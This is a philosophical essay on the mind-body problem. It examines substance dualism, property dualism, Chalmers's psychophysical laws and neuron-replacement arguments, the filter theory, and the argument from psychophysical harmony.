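But the soul doesn't explain why the gardener's brain comes with a soul, or why damage to a particular part of that brain changes what she sees. William Hasker holds that a nervous system generates a soul once it is complex enough, which is as puzzling as the claim that brains produce experience. Those who think God creates each soul avoid this problem by relying on God, as Berkeley did. Substance dualism removes the question of why pain exists at all, or at least replaces it with the question of why souls exist, but it still needs a law or a creator to connect brains with experience.

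### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul that only thinks could move the body (*Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, 2009). She wrote that a thing's movement depends on how much it is pushed, the manner of the push, and the surface and shape of what pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and shape requires extension. Descartes's soul has no extension, so it can't touch anything.

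Descartes replied that we have separate basic notions for the body, the soul and the union of the two, and that we go wrong when we use one to explain another. He thought Elisabeth was trying to understand the soul's action on the body as if it were one body's action on another. As an analogy, he noted that many of his contemporaries thought of a stone's weight as a real thing, distinct from the stone, which carries it downwards. They were wrong about weight, but they could easily conceive how it moved the stone without imagining one surface pressing on another. Descartes thought nature gave us this idea so that we could understand how the soul moves the body.

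Elisabeth didn't see why a false theory of weight should help anyone understand how the soul moves the body. Since the theory was false, she could as easily conclude that nothing immaterial moves bodies. She said she would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul than to believe that an immaterial thing could move a body. She also found it hard to see why a soul that could exist without a body should lose its power to reason because of a bodily disturbance such as "the vapours".

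In his second answer Descartes said that we learn of the union through the senses and everyday life, not through philosophy. He had already written in the *Meditations* that he was not in his body "as a pilot in a vessel", since a pilot sees damage to his ship but we feel pain when our bodies are hurt. He now admitted that people can't clearly conceive the union and the distinctness of soul and body at the same time, because they would have to think of them as both one thing and two. He invited Elisabeth to attribute matter and extension to the soul, which he said was just to conceive it as united to the body.

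Later dualists have a simpler reply: causes need not push. Magnets attract iron across a gap, and fields move particles, although fields and particles are very different. Many also appeal to Hume's argument that we never perceive anything that binds a cause to its effect, only one event following another. If we don't understand how one billiard ball moves another, it is unfair to reject souls because we don't understand how they move arms. These replies answer Elisabeth's original objection, which assumed that causes must push, but they leave open whether physical causes already account for everything the body does.

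It also doesn't answer the point she made in July 1643, in her last letter of the exchange, to which no reply from Descartes survives. She wrote that the senses show that the soul moves the body, but not how. She inferred that the soul has properties we don't know about, and that extension might be one of them. This is Arnauld's objection, but she adds a reason to take it seriously. If the soul can do something that nothing in our idea of it explains, that idea probably leaves something out, and Descartes can't use it to show that the soul takes up no space.

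### Two souls and two bodies

Jaegwon Kim developed a more precise objection, the pairing problem, in *Lonely Souls* (2001) and later work. Suppose two identical guns go off at the same moment and hit two identical targets. The left gun's position and direction, and the path its bullet took, make it true that this gun hit the left target.

Suppose that the gardener and her neighbour have exactly similar bodies and, for a moment, exactly similar states of mind. Each decides to raise an arm, and both arms go up. The dualist says that her soul raised her arm and his soul raised his, but the decisions, movements and times would all be the same if her soul had raised his arm and his soul had raised hers. If souls have no location, we can't say that hers is nearer to her arm or aimed at it. Saying that her soul is joined to her body doesn't help either, if being joined just means that the two affect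 each other.

The gardener and her neighbour are rarely in the same state of mind in real life, but this doesn't help much, because a thought about blossom or coffee doesn't determine which arm is whose. The University of Notre Dame's *Arguments against dualism* reports that Kim traced the problem to souls having no location, not to their being immaterial, and thought it would also arise for one soul acting on another. It is even unclear what makes the gardener's soul and her neighbour's two souls rather than one. Kant argued that only location could distinguish two substances that were otherwise exactly alike. A dualist may have to say that souls are distinct without anything making them so.

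Some dualists reply that souls are in space. Samuel Clarke held this in the eighteenth century and Hermann Lotze in the nineteenth, and Hasker and W. D. Hart have defended it more recently. If the gardener's soul is in her head, its location can explain why it acts on her brain, just as a gun's position helps explain why it hits the target in front of it. Having a location does not make a soul physical, because it still lacks mass and charge and is still the kind of thing that thinks. But a soul that fills a region seems to have a left half and a right half. Clarke and Lotze answered that a thing can be extended without having parts, which is hard to picture but not obviously contradictory. Lotze also said that the soul is wherever it interacts with the brain, but if the interaction determines the soul's location, that location can't explain why the soul is paired with that brain.

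Foster and Peter Unger suggest instead that a soul can have a power to affect one particular body. A key opens any lock of the right shape, but the gardener's soul would move only her body and not a perfect copy of it. Alternatively, a law of nature could link this soul with this body. Both proposals are coherent, and Kim's argument fails if causes can be paired with effects without some further relation to explain the pairing. But the familiar laws of physics apply to every electron alike, whereas on these proposals each new person would bring a new basic power or law specific to that person. The soul must also act on the right neurons within the body, and a brain's neurons and their connections change throughout life.

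A more general law could link each soul with the brain that generated it. This avoids a separate law for every person, but the same question then arises about which brain generated which soul. If two brains became complex enough at the same instant and two souls appeared, what would make one of them the product of the gardener's brain? Hasker can answer that it appeared in her head, because he also gives souls a location. His version handles pairing better than Descartes's does. It also fits the evidence about injuries and anaesthetics, since he thinks the soul depends on the brain for most of its operations and even for its existence. But a soul that the brain produces, sustains and contains is much less independent than the one Descartes argued for, and someone who accepts that much dependence may wonder whether the brain could have the experiences itself.

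## Property dualism

Property dualists hold that a person is a physical object with no soul, but that some of her properties are not physical. A gardener's brain has a mass and a temperature, and after an hour's weeding it also has a backache, which is a further, non-physical property. Property dualists therefore don't have to explain which soul belongs to which body. Critics doubt that the position is stable. They argue that anyone who believes in non-physical experiences should either accept non-physical things as well or go back to physicalism.

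### Irreducible words and irreducible properties

Vintiadis points out in *Property Dualism* that philosophers also use the name in a weaker sense, associated with non-reductive physicalism. Non-reductive physicalists, such as Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam, think that nobody could translate talk about minds into the vocabulary of physics. Many ordinary words are like this. No chemist could define "fence", because people make fences from wood, wire and thorn bushes, yet any particular fence is nothing more than its materials and their arrangement. Putnam thought that pain was similar, since creatures with very different nervous systems could all be in pain. Weir (2024), in *Property Dualism Implies Substance Dualism*, describes this view as at most a dualism of concepts or language.

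The two views disagree about an atom-for-atom copy of the gardener. A non-reductive physicalist says the copy must have her backache, although no physical term means "backache". A property dualist says the copy could have lacked the ache if the laws of nature had been different. The rest of this section concerns only property dualism, the stronger view.

### Chalmers's basic laws

Chalmers is the best-known property dualist. He argues from the possibility of zombies that experience does not follow logically from the physical facts, but he thinks zombies probably could not exist in our world. He therefore proposes that basic psychophysical laws connect brains with experience. Like the law of gravity, these laws hold in our world but could have been different. He calls this position naturalistic dualism. He takes physical laws to form a closed system, so the new laws add to physics without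 interfering with it. This raises the question of what effects experiences could have.

Chalmers expects these laws to be few and simple, like those of physics. They are hard to find because no instrument detects experience, so we have to rely on our own experiences, other people's reports and a general preference for simple theories. Chalmers proposes three principles on this basis, and he is much more confident in some than in others.

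According to Chalmers's principle of structural coherence, experience has the same structure as awareness, by which he means the information a person can use directly to control what they do and say. For example, the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. A scientist who knew only how a person's brain processed light could therefore work out which colours look alike to that person, but not what red is like, because someone whose reds and greens were swapped could have experiences with the same structure.

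Chalmers doesn't regard this principle as a basic law, because awareness is too complicated to appear in one. He thinks almost everyone takes the principle for granted. But there is reason to be cautious, because we learn about other people's experiences mainly from their reports, and people can report only what they are aware of. Experiences outside awareness would therefore rarely show up in the data.

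Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance holds that any two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organization lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on the earlier states of the other parts and on outside inputs, but leaves out what the parts are made of. The principle is not a basic law either, but Chalmers argues for it in detail.

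Chalmers's candidate for a basic law is the double-aspect theory of information, in which he suggests that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. Following the engineer Claude Shannon, he thinks of information as a position in a space of possible states. The pink of the blossom occupies one position in the three-dimensional space of colours, and the same space appears in both the gardener's visual processing and her experience. If Chalmers is right, the law would explain why the two share a structure, and why experience depends on how a system is organized rather than what it is made of.

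He calls this idea "extremely speculative". It leaves open whether all information comes with experience or only some of it. That is a large gap, since almost any physical object carries some information and a law of consciousness should specify which systems are conscious.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Many people find organizational invariance hard to believe. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle copy the organization of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems equally bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce a mind, and they do. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) To get beyond this exchange of intuitions, he imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing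 headache. He then supposes that there could be a Robot with silicon chips for neurons and exactly his organization, but no experience. He argues against this supposition roughly as follows:

1. If Robot has no experience, there could be a series of people between Chalmers and Robot, each with one more chip in place of a neuron, and all with the same organization.
2. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or by fading.
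3. It does not disappear suddenly, because replacing one neuron could not turn a vivid experience into none.
4. It does not fade, because then someone in the middle would be fully rational and yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
5. So Robot has experience after all.

Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the rest of the brain works as before. If experience disappeared suddenly, a surgeon could switch a whole field of vision on and off by swapping one neuron. A cut-off at 25 or 50 per cent silicon would be arbitrary. Chalmers says no known basic law contains a jump like this.

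In the step about fading, Chalmers calls the person in the middle of the series Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees a pale pink. Joe hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. But his brain has the same organization as Chalmers's, so he still complains about the noise and praises the bright uniforms. He can sort dozens of shades of red that all look the same to him. If judgements depend on how a brain functions, he also believes what he says, and no amount of attention would correct him.

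In ordinary cases of fading, such as falling asleep, people's experiences become duller, but their abilities decline too, and they don't insist that they are wide awake. Robot's false reports are also less puzzling than Joe's, because Robot has no conscious subject who could be mistaken. Joe is conscious, attentive and sane. As far as we know, people in that condition can usually tell whether they have a splitting headache. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe can too than that his judgements could be so wrong about his experience.

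John Searle described a more frightening possibility. As chips replace your neurons, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could support this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons behave as they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. He admits that this answer fails against a dualist "of a very strong variety", such as Descartes, who could say that the thought occurs in the soul.

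Chalmers also has an argument about what kind of experience a copy would have. Suppose his silicon copy would see blue where he sees red. Then there must be two people in the series who differ in no more than a tenth of their brains but whose experiences differ noticeably. Surgeons could install the relevant silicon circuit in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flipped it, an apple in front of him would go from looking red to looking blue, or back again, and he would notice nothing. Chalmers originally thought this argument was stronger than the one about fading, but he has since come to think the opposite.

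Together the arguments are meant to establish a law of nature, not a logical truth. Chalmers thinks that copies of the brain in silicon, or even in water pipes, would be conscious in our world, but that zombies are logically possible. A physicalist could also accept this law. If no chip could do a neuron's job, the law would not apply to chips.

### Whether experience must fade or vanish

The argument's weakest point is the claim that rational people can't be so wrong about their experiences. Patients with a rare form of blindness insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. Block objects that Joe is impaired too, because his introspection is failing. Saying that nothing is wrong with him because his brain functions normally assumes that only functioning matters, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers's evidence also comes entirely from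 creatures with neurons, so it gives little guidance about what to expect once the neurons are gone.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, has a better objection, because it doesn't require Joe to be wrong about his experiences. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace the bronze with gold bit by bit, without changing the statue's shape, at some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue. But there is never a faded bronze statue, or a bronze statue of somebody else. If consciousness is essentially a pattern of activity in a brain, the same could be true of Joe. It would be indeterminate whether he has the vivid experience of the game, because it would be indeterminate whether he still has a brain, though he would definitely have no other experience. No conscious person would then be mistaken, and experience wouldn't suddenly vanish.

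This depends on two controversial assumptions. The first is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers finds hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals would be surprising. The second is that experiences depend on a pattern across the whole brain. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision, and Joe would hear the crowd and see nothing while insisting that he saw the players. Mogensen thinks the remaining neurons support hearing only as part of the larger pattern, so hearing and sight become indeterminate together.

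Mogensen adds that even a sudden loss might not be absurd. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, each time more faintly, the writing fades, but the sentence still describes bright socks until it disappears. Perhaps experience fades in the same way, and its content stays vivid until the experience is gone.

The statue objection helps physicalists more than dualists. If an experience is a kind of brain activity, vagueness about what counts as a brain naturally carries over to experience. For a property dualist, experience is something beyond brain activity, and a basic law determines when it occurs. A law that mentioned brains or neurons would either have vague conditions, unlike any basic law we know, or draw an arbitrary line. So the replacement argument gives someone who already accepts psychophysical laws a good reason to think those laws concern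 organization. The argument is much weaker against a physicalist who identifies experience with brain activity.

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness*, argues that if vagueness is only a feature of language, the psychophysical laws must be so precise that a slight change to one particle could determine whether an object was conscious. He finds this deeply implausible and concludes that property dualists should regard all large objects as conscious. Chalmers could reply that experience may already be extremely faint at the threshold, so the particle would make only a tiny difference. He could also remove the threshold by attributing experience to all information.

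### Why Jackson and Kim stopped at properties

Frank Jackson and Jaegwon Kim both argued that experience is not wholly physical, but neither believed in souls. Jackson used his argument about Mary to conclude that experiences have features that a complete physical description omits. The argument is not about what kind of thing has those features. Jackson accepted that they arise from brain processes and have no effects on the physical world.

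By the late 1990s Jackson had given up this view and returned to physicalism, partly because of its claim that the qualities of experience have no effects. If that were true, the redness of Mary's experience wouldn't be why she gasps when she sees the rose, and it would leave no trace in her memory. Our conviction that physics leaves something out would also have some other cause, so it would be poor evidence that it does.

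Jackson still had to explain why Mary seems to learn a new fact. *Mind and Illusion* (2003) argues that seeing red is being in a state that represents something as being a certain way. The striking quality Mary seems to discover is one that her experience attributes to the rose, not an extra property of the experience, just as a story can describe a scaly dragon without being scaly. What she gains is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine this state. This explanation has the same problem as the ability reply, which is that Mary could have guessed wrongly about what red was like. Even if it fails, a property dualist who holds that experience has no effects must still answer Jackson's point about evidence.

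Kim thought scientists could in principle reduce beliefs and desires to the roles they play in behaviour, but not the felt qualities of experience. He called his position physicalism "or something near enough". He rejected souls because of the pairing problem. In his textbook he treated the claim that all substances are physical as a starting point for discussion.

Weir thinks property dualists have no good reason to stop short of accepting souls. They usually object that souls couldn't interact with bodies, but Kim and Chalmers both admit that non-physical properties face problems about interaction too. That is fair as a general point, but Weir overlooks a problem Kim raises specifically for souls. If two souls have no location, something must connect each of them with the right body, whereas a brain needs nothing to connect it with its own properties.

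### Whether experiences need a non-physical bearer

Susan Schneider (2009) argues in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance* that a non-physical property can't belong to a physical thing. One theory holds that an object is a bundle of properties, and Schneider asks why a bundle that includes a backache should count as physical. On the rival theory, an object also contains a substratum, which holds the properties. But a substratum has no character of its own, so presumably only its properties could make it physical, and according to property dualism, some of those are non-physical.

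Property dualists can accept that a brain with experiences is a hybrid. They hold that there is no second object, but not that all the brain's properties are physical. On some theories, an object has its properties by being related to them rather than by containing them, so a non-physical property would not be an ingredient of the brain.

Schneider also argues that the mind and the brain must be different things, because a brain could exist without experience and a mind could not. But the same reasoning would make a gardener and the woman who gardens two different people, because the woman could have existed without ever gardening and a gardener could not. "Gardener" is a name for a person who gardens, and "mind" may likewise be a name for a brain that has experiences.

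Schneider's remaining argument starts from Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Property dualists agree that nobody would find experience there, so Schneider asks why a brain would be a suitable thing to have it. They can reply that a basic law gives the brain experience, and that an object can have a property its parts don't explain. A soul whose whole nature is to be conscious would be a more obvious thing to have experiences, which is some reason to prefer souls but doesn't show that brains can't have them.

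Dean Zimmerman's argument is harder to answer. The gardener's brain has no exact boundary. Some atoms are entering or leaving it, so a great many collections of atoms are equally good candidates to be her brain. Usually this doesn't matter, because only our use of the word "brain" is imprecise. But Zimmerman (2020) points out that vague terms can't express perfectly natural properties, the kind that would appear in a complete basic description of the world. If experience is such a property, the laws must attach it to something definite, and our use of the word "brain" surely doesn't determine what that is.

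As Weir explains the argument, the property dualist then has to suppose that some undiscovered physical object with exact boundaries has the gardener's experiences. Zimmerman thinks this is no less speculative than supposing there is a soul. A property dualist might instead choose an object that physicists already accept, such as a particle or the whole of space. But it's odd to think that the gardener's backache belongs to one particle in her head, and if it belongs to the whole of space, so does her neighbour's. A better reply is that the laws attach experience to a precise pattern of activity, and that the experience belongs to whatever has the pattern. Several overlapping collections of atoms might then have the pattern, and the dualist would have to say whether there are several aches or one that they share.

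Weir's own argument reverses the zombie argument, as in the case of the perfect delusion. He imagines a whole ghost world, which contains all our experiences but nothing physical, and again concludes that there is at least one non-physical substance. Cucu (2024) calls this the parity argument in *The Mind-Body Problem and Metaphysics*, a review of Weir's earlier book.

The reply to the delusion can also be made here, since the gardener's own ache might need her brain even if an exactly similar ache would not. Chalmers made a similar objection to an argument of Saul Kripke's. Weir answers that a physicalist could then make the same reply about zombies, since their atoms might not be the very atoms we have.

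But the two cases differ. Physicalists hold that anything with the right physical properties must be conscious, so a single possible zombie would refute them, whatever atoms it was made of. Property dualists hold only that our own aches belong to physical things, and the possibility of ghosts doesn't contradict this. So the parity argument doesn't force them to accept souls, although it does commit them to the possibility of beings without bodies that feel exactly as we do.

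If psychophysical laws could have given pains to non-physical beings, it's fair to ask how much property dualism gains by saying that they give them to brains. Lycan (2012) thinks that souls are at least as believable as non-physical properties, and that substance dualism comes out ahead in two respects. Schneider describes a modest version of substance dualism in which the mind is just a bundle of experiences, located where the brain is and linked to it by Chalmers's psychophysical laws. Because this mind has a location, the view has an answer to the pairing problem. It differs from property dualism mainly in treating the experiences as a second thing in the same place as the brain, rather than as properties of the brain.

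Chalmers has become more open to substance dualism. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he doubted Descartes's version and said that his own position did not require it, but according to Schneider he neither asserted nor denied that all substances are physical. In an email to her in August 2009 he described himself as "reasonably sympathetic but agnostic" about substance dualism. Weir reports that he has since suggested that the serious alternatives to physicalism are forms of panpsychism and substance dualism. That would exclude property dualism, the view he is best known for, although his psychophysical laws could still hold if they linked physical processes to souls or bundles of experiences instead of to non-physical properties of the brain.

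## Whether calling consciousness fundamental explains it

Dualists and idealists disagree about what has an experience such as a gardener's backache, but they agree that nobody can derive the experience from anything that isn't mental. Critics complain that calling consciousness fundamental names the mystery without solving it. The philosopher Eugene Mills made this complaint in a symposium on Chalmers's 1995 paper about the hard problem. He argued that laws linking brain states to experiences are at best a sophisticated set of correlations, and that finding correlations is an easy problem. He said that appealing to such laws is like explaining why a sheep is black by saying that it belongs to the class of black things.

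### What physicists gained from charge

Chalmers had compared experience to electric charge, which physicists took as basic when they could not derive it from mechanics. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, he replies to Mills with the example of gravity instead. Newton explained the fall of apples by one simple force, when he could have just compiled a table of how long they take to fall from various heights. Some of Newton's contemporaries objected that he had not said why the force exists. He hadn't, but he had still explained why the apple fell.

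Chalmers concludes that a good explanation leaves something unexplained but makes it as simple as possible. The sheep explanation fails because it is as complicated as the fact it is supposed to explain. The claim that certain oscillations yield consciousness would fail too, since a law about something as complex as brain oscillations would itself need explaining. Mills may want a proof that brain states constitute experience, but Chalmers calls that the "impossible problem" and doesn't claim to solve it.

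This answers Mills in principle, but Newton had a formula, which also covered the Moon and the tides. Maxwell's equations implied the existence of electromagnetic waves before anyone had produced radio waves in a laboratory. Nobody has found a psychophysical law that does anything comparable, and Chalmers accepts that theories of consciousness will always be more speculative than other theories. So dualists have a reasonable plan for an explanation but have carried out little of it.

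Charge and experience also differ in how we know about them. Physicists accepted charge because it explained how bodies move, whereas each of us is aware of our own experience. This gives us a better reason to believe in experience than anyone had to believe in charge. But it also means we could be justified in believing in experience even if it explains nothing else, which was never true of charge.

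### Three things to explain

When people ask for an explanation of consciousness, they may want to know any of three things:

- **Existence:** why there is any experience at all.
- **Matching:** why a particular brain state goes with pain, say, and not with the smell of coffee or with nothing.
- **Talk:** why people say that they are conscious and that their consciousness is hard to explain.

Chalmers calls the question about how people talk about consciousness the "meta-problem of consciousness". It is an easy problem in his sense, because it concerns what people say and judge. The main positions answer the three questions differently.

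| Position | Existence | Matching | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism with a brute identity | Some brain states are experiences, and nothing explains why | The same identities settle it | Brain mechanisms, which include the experiences |
| Illusionism | There is no experience of the kind that seems to need explaining | There is nothing to match, only a false appearance to explain | Brain mechanisms |
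| Dualism | Basic, or the result of a basic law | Laws that nobody has yet found | Brain mechanisms, unless experiences also act on the brain |
| Idealism | Basic | Rules for how experiences appear as brains | The course of experience itself, which appears as a speaking body |

Only illusionists can answer why phenomenal consciousness exists without stopping at something basic, and they do so by denying that it exists. Theists can say that God wanted there to be conscious beings, but God's own mind is then basic. Nobody can work out a brute identity such as "pain is this brain state" from the physical facts, as an ideal reasoner could work out that water is H2O. Physicalists who accept such an identity seem to do better than dualists because it sounds like an explanation.

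The existence question therefore doesn't clearly favour any of the positions that accept experience. The comparison depends more on matching, where scientists have a great deal of evidence.

### Why experience follows the brain

According to Mørch, the evidence from injuries, drugs and brain scans suggests that experience supervenes on the brain, meaning that experience never changes without some change in the brain. But plenty of brain activity makes no difference to what anyone feels.

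In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, Herbert Feigl (1967), a leading early defender of the identity theory, imagines an "autocerebroscope", a device that shows a person the nerve currents in her own brain as they occur. Suppose the gardener watches the screen as she gets angrier about slugs, and a pattern on it grows with her anger. An identity theorist and a dualist who believes in strict correlations would both predict this, so the evidence alone can't decide between them. Feigl concludes that the step from correlation to identity is a matter of philosophical interpretation, and that simplicity is one reason to take it.

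He objects that the laws these dualists propose are "dangling". Charge appears in many laws, so physicists can detect it by its effects on magnets, chemicals and wires. If a brain state produces an ache and the ache has no effects, a law leads from physics to the ache, but none leads back. In 1959 the physicalist J. J. C. Smart added that such laws would have a peculiar "smell", because they would concern huge collections of neurons, whereas other basic laws concern simple things.

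Chalmers can answer Smart, since he agrees that a basic law must be simple and suggests one about information, not neurons. He has less to say to Feigl. He admits that it is inelegant for consciousness to dangle from physical processes without affecting them, and he would prefer to avoid this view. A dualist can avoid it by holding that experiences affect the brain, but then has to show that physical causes leave anything for experiences to cause.

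In Feigl's own identity theory, the neuroscientist's term and the gardener's word "anger" refer to one thing, which the neuroscientist knows by inference and the gardener knows by having it. This doesn't mean that her anger looks like grey tissue. Feigl even says that the data of experience are the reality that some terms in neurophysiology denote. An idealist could agree and add that what is true of these few brain processes is true of everything else.

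Physicalists seem to need the fewest basic assumptions, but only by a small margin. They have one basic kind of property where dualists have two, but both need equally general and equally simple principles connecting brain states with experiences, whether they call them laws or identities. Even a physicalist who agrees with Papineau that identities need no explanation has to say which identities hold, and can learn this only from the correlations between brain states and experiences. Simplicity also favors physicalism only if physicalism can be true, and the zombie argument is meant to show that it can't.

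Like physicalists, idealists posit only one basic kind of property. In Kastrup's version, the gardener's brain is what her experience looks like from outside, so we should expect the two to change together. On this view, when an iron rod damages a brain, as happened to Phineas Gage, one mental process disrupts another, and observers see this as metal passing through tissue. But Kastrup still needs a rule for why pain looks like one pattern of firing and pleasure like another. In *The Quest to Solve Problems That Don't Exist* (2017), he grants that the effects of physical interference with the brain are among the challenges idealists face. Idealism's simplicity is also provisional, because it depends on being able to rebuild all of physics from experience.

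### The brain as a filter

One can also accept the correlations but deny that the brain produces experience. In an 1898 lecture on immortality, William James granted that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that a function need not be production. A kettle produces steam, while a prism only changes light that comes from elsewhere. He suggested that the brain might likewise let through and shape a consciousness that exists independently of it. Aldous Huxley described a similar idea in *The Doors of Perception* (1954), an essay about taking mescaline, where he called the brain a "reducing valve".

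A substance dualist can hold the filter theory, with the soul as the source of consciousness, and so can a cosmic idealist. Both can explain why brain damage changes experience, just as a broken radio distorts a programme made somewhere else. But physicalists can explain this too, so to support their view over physicalism, filter theorists need a case in which the brain does less and the person experiences more.

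Kastrup thinks psychedelic drugs provide one. His main example is a study of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, published by Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues in 2012. They scanned 30 healthy volunteers, giving each an injection of placebo and one of the drug. They measured blood flow in the brains of 15 volunteers and blood oxygen, which changes with neurons' activity, in the other 15. The volunteers reported profound changes in consciousness, but the researchers found only decreases in both measures. The largest were in regions that connect many others, such as the thalamus and the cingulate cortex. The more activity fell in the front of the brain's midline, the stronger the effects people reported.

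This looks like what one would expect if the drug had partly opened a valve. Kastrup interprets it differently. In his theory, brain activity is what a mind's separation from the cosmic mind looks like, so less activity can go with a weaker separation and a wider experience.

Other studies make the pattern much less clear. In 1997 Franz Vollenweider and colleagues gave psilocybin to ten volunteers and found that their brains used more glucose, especially in frontal areas. In a 2016 study, Carhart-Harris's group gave LSD to 20 volunteers. Blood flow to the visual cortex rose, and it rose more in people who reported stronger visual hallucinations. In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues found that the magnetic signals from people's brains became more varied under psilocybin, LSD and ketamine. In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues reported that, in seven volunteers they had scanned repeatedly,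 psilocybin disrupted the usual coordination between brain regions over three times as much as a stimulant did.

Total brain activity may be the wrong thing to measure, because a drug could reduce blood flow while changing which neurons fire together, and a physicalist would expect experience to depend on the pattern. Kastrup can reply that more varied activity does not necessarily mean richer experience, since television static is more varied than a film. That is a good reason not to treat signal variety as a measure of experience, but it doesn't show that experience became richer while the brain did less.

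Brain injuries are also hard for the filter theory to explain. If a stroke destroys the part of the cortex that processes colour, the patient may lose colour in sight and sometimes in imagination too. If the brain were a filter, damage should let more experience through at least as often as less. A filter theorist could reply that each part of the brain admits one kind of experience, so losing the colour area blocks colour. But then the brain determines which experiences occur in just as much detail as physicalists claim, and the consciousness behind the filter explains nothing about them. The filter view remains possible, and it may appeal to someone with other reasons to believe in a soul or a cosmic mind, but the scans give it little independent support.

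### Why pain goes with avoidance

Even if we knew every psychophysical law, the match between how experiences feel and how we behave would still look oddly convenient. When the gardener pricks her finger, a brain state makes her pull her hand away and be careful with pins in future, and that state goes with pain. If the laws are basic and could have been different, the same state could have gone with pleasure, and she would have pulled her hand away from something that felt delightful. Eating could likewise have felt agonizing, and she would still have reached for more.

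Our feelings suit what we do. Pain, for example, is bad and gives us a reason to avoid its cause, which we do. Philosophers call this fit between experience and behaviour psychophysical harmony.

Evolution doesn't explain why pain goes with avoidance. Goff points out in *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* (Scientific American) that creatures with pain and pleasure swapped would behave exactly as we do and leave just as many descendants. Natural selection can favour a brain state that makes animals withdraw from pins, but it has no influence on the law that makes this state hurt. Biologists who say we evolved to feel pain because it makes us avoid injury already assume this connection between pain and avoidance.

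Cutter and Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that the fit is evidence for God. They also describe a second kind of fit, between experiences and what people say about them. If a machine printed "LOUD" just before it made a loud noise and "HIGH" just before a high one, a common cause inside the machine would explain why each word went with a particular sound, but not why the words were true of the sounds. Similarly, brain processes make us say that red looks more like orange than like green, and our experiences happen to match. If the laws had made us experience only an unchanging buzz, we would have said the same thing and been wrong.

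Their argument is roughly this:

1. Most of the psychophysical laws we can conceive of would produce a bad fit between experience and behaviour, including some of the simplest, such as a law that gives every physical state the same buzzing noise.
2. So a good fit is very unlikely if nobody designed the laws and the universe has no purpose.
3. A good God would have a reason to want creatures whose feelings make sense of their actions, so a good fit is much more likely if there is such a God.
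4. So the fit is strong evidence for God, unless God's existence was extremely improbable to begin with.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. If the fit is 50 times more likely if God exists than if not, someone who initially thinks atheism ten times more probable than theism should then think theism five times more probable than atheism.

Adam Pautz finds the puzzle deeply troubling, but doubts that we should give God a high enough probability at the start. He asks why we shouldn't equally believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much cheese there is. Cutter and Crummett reply that a perfectly good being who knows what is valuable is a simpler hypothesis than one with an arbitrary taste for cheese. This seems right, but their estimate that the fit is at least 50 times more likely if God exists rests on little more than a judgement about which laws a good God would choose. Such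 a God might well make pain suit behaviour, but might also have made much less pain. Cutter and Crummett accept that suffering counts against theism, but think the fit could outweigh it.

Goff calls the step to God "a bit of an overreaction". He prefers goal-directed basic laws, on which present events depend partly on what would bring experience and behaviour into harmony. Bradford Saad suggests a law by which an experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it. Cutter and Crummett consider such laws close to theism, since both views have the universe aiming at something good. But anyone who adopts these laws gives up the hope that the psychophysical laws will resemble the other laws of physics.

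Other critics deny that there is a coincidence. They suggest that pain may be bad only because we avoid it, in which case whatever we avoided would be bad. Cutter and Crummett reply by imagining a mind that has no body but feels exactly what a torture victim feels. This mind can't flinch or flee, yet its experience still seems terrible. The reply is convincing about pain, although it assumes that we can conceive of such a mind.

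A more promising reply is that pain couldn't have had pleasure's effects. Mørch argues that if pain has any power, it is the power to make its subject try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain without this mental effect, but answer that its physical effects could still have been different. We can suppose without contradiction that the gardener's pain puts out a candle on the other side of the world, or moves particles in her brain in ways that don't help her avoid pins. So for a dualist, Mørch's claim explains why the gardener tries to escape the pain but not why her hand moves when she tries.

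An idealist may be able to use Mørch's reply more fully. If the gardener's body is the appearance of her experiences, then her pain, her effort to escape it and the movement of her hand are all ultimately mental. The idealist has to explain only why an effort to withdraw looks like a withdrawing hand. Cutter and Crummett maintain that their argument holds for idealists too, but the idealist's question seems smaller than the dualist's, at least for idealists who think that behaviour is how the gardener's own efforts appear. It is no smaller for idealists who start from the experience of the universe and add rules to get hers.

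Physicalists can say that pain is identical to the state that makes people withdraw, so neither could occur without the other. Cutter and Crummett reply that before looking at the evidence, we couldn't have ruled out that pain was the state that makes people reach for more. They conclude that pain's identity with the withdrawal state should surprise us as much as the dualist's law linking the two.

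This underestimates what the identity implies. If pain is a certain brain state, God could not have made it a different one, just as God could not have made water something other than H2O. God could choose which creatures to make but not which of their states hurt, so appealing to God doesn't explain the match either. The match therefore supports theism only for someone who takes seriously the possibility that it could have been different. Cutter and Crummett accept that their argument probably won't persuade anyone who is certain of physicalism. The argument makes a brute identity look lucky, but it is a bigger problem for the dualist, who says that the match really could have been different.

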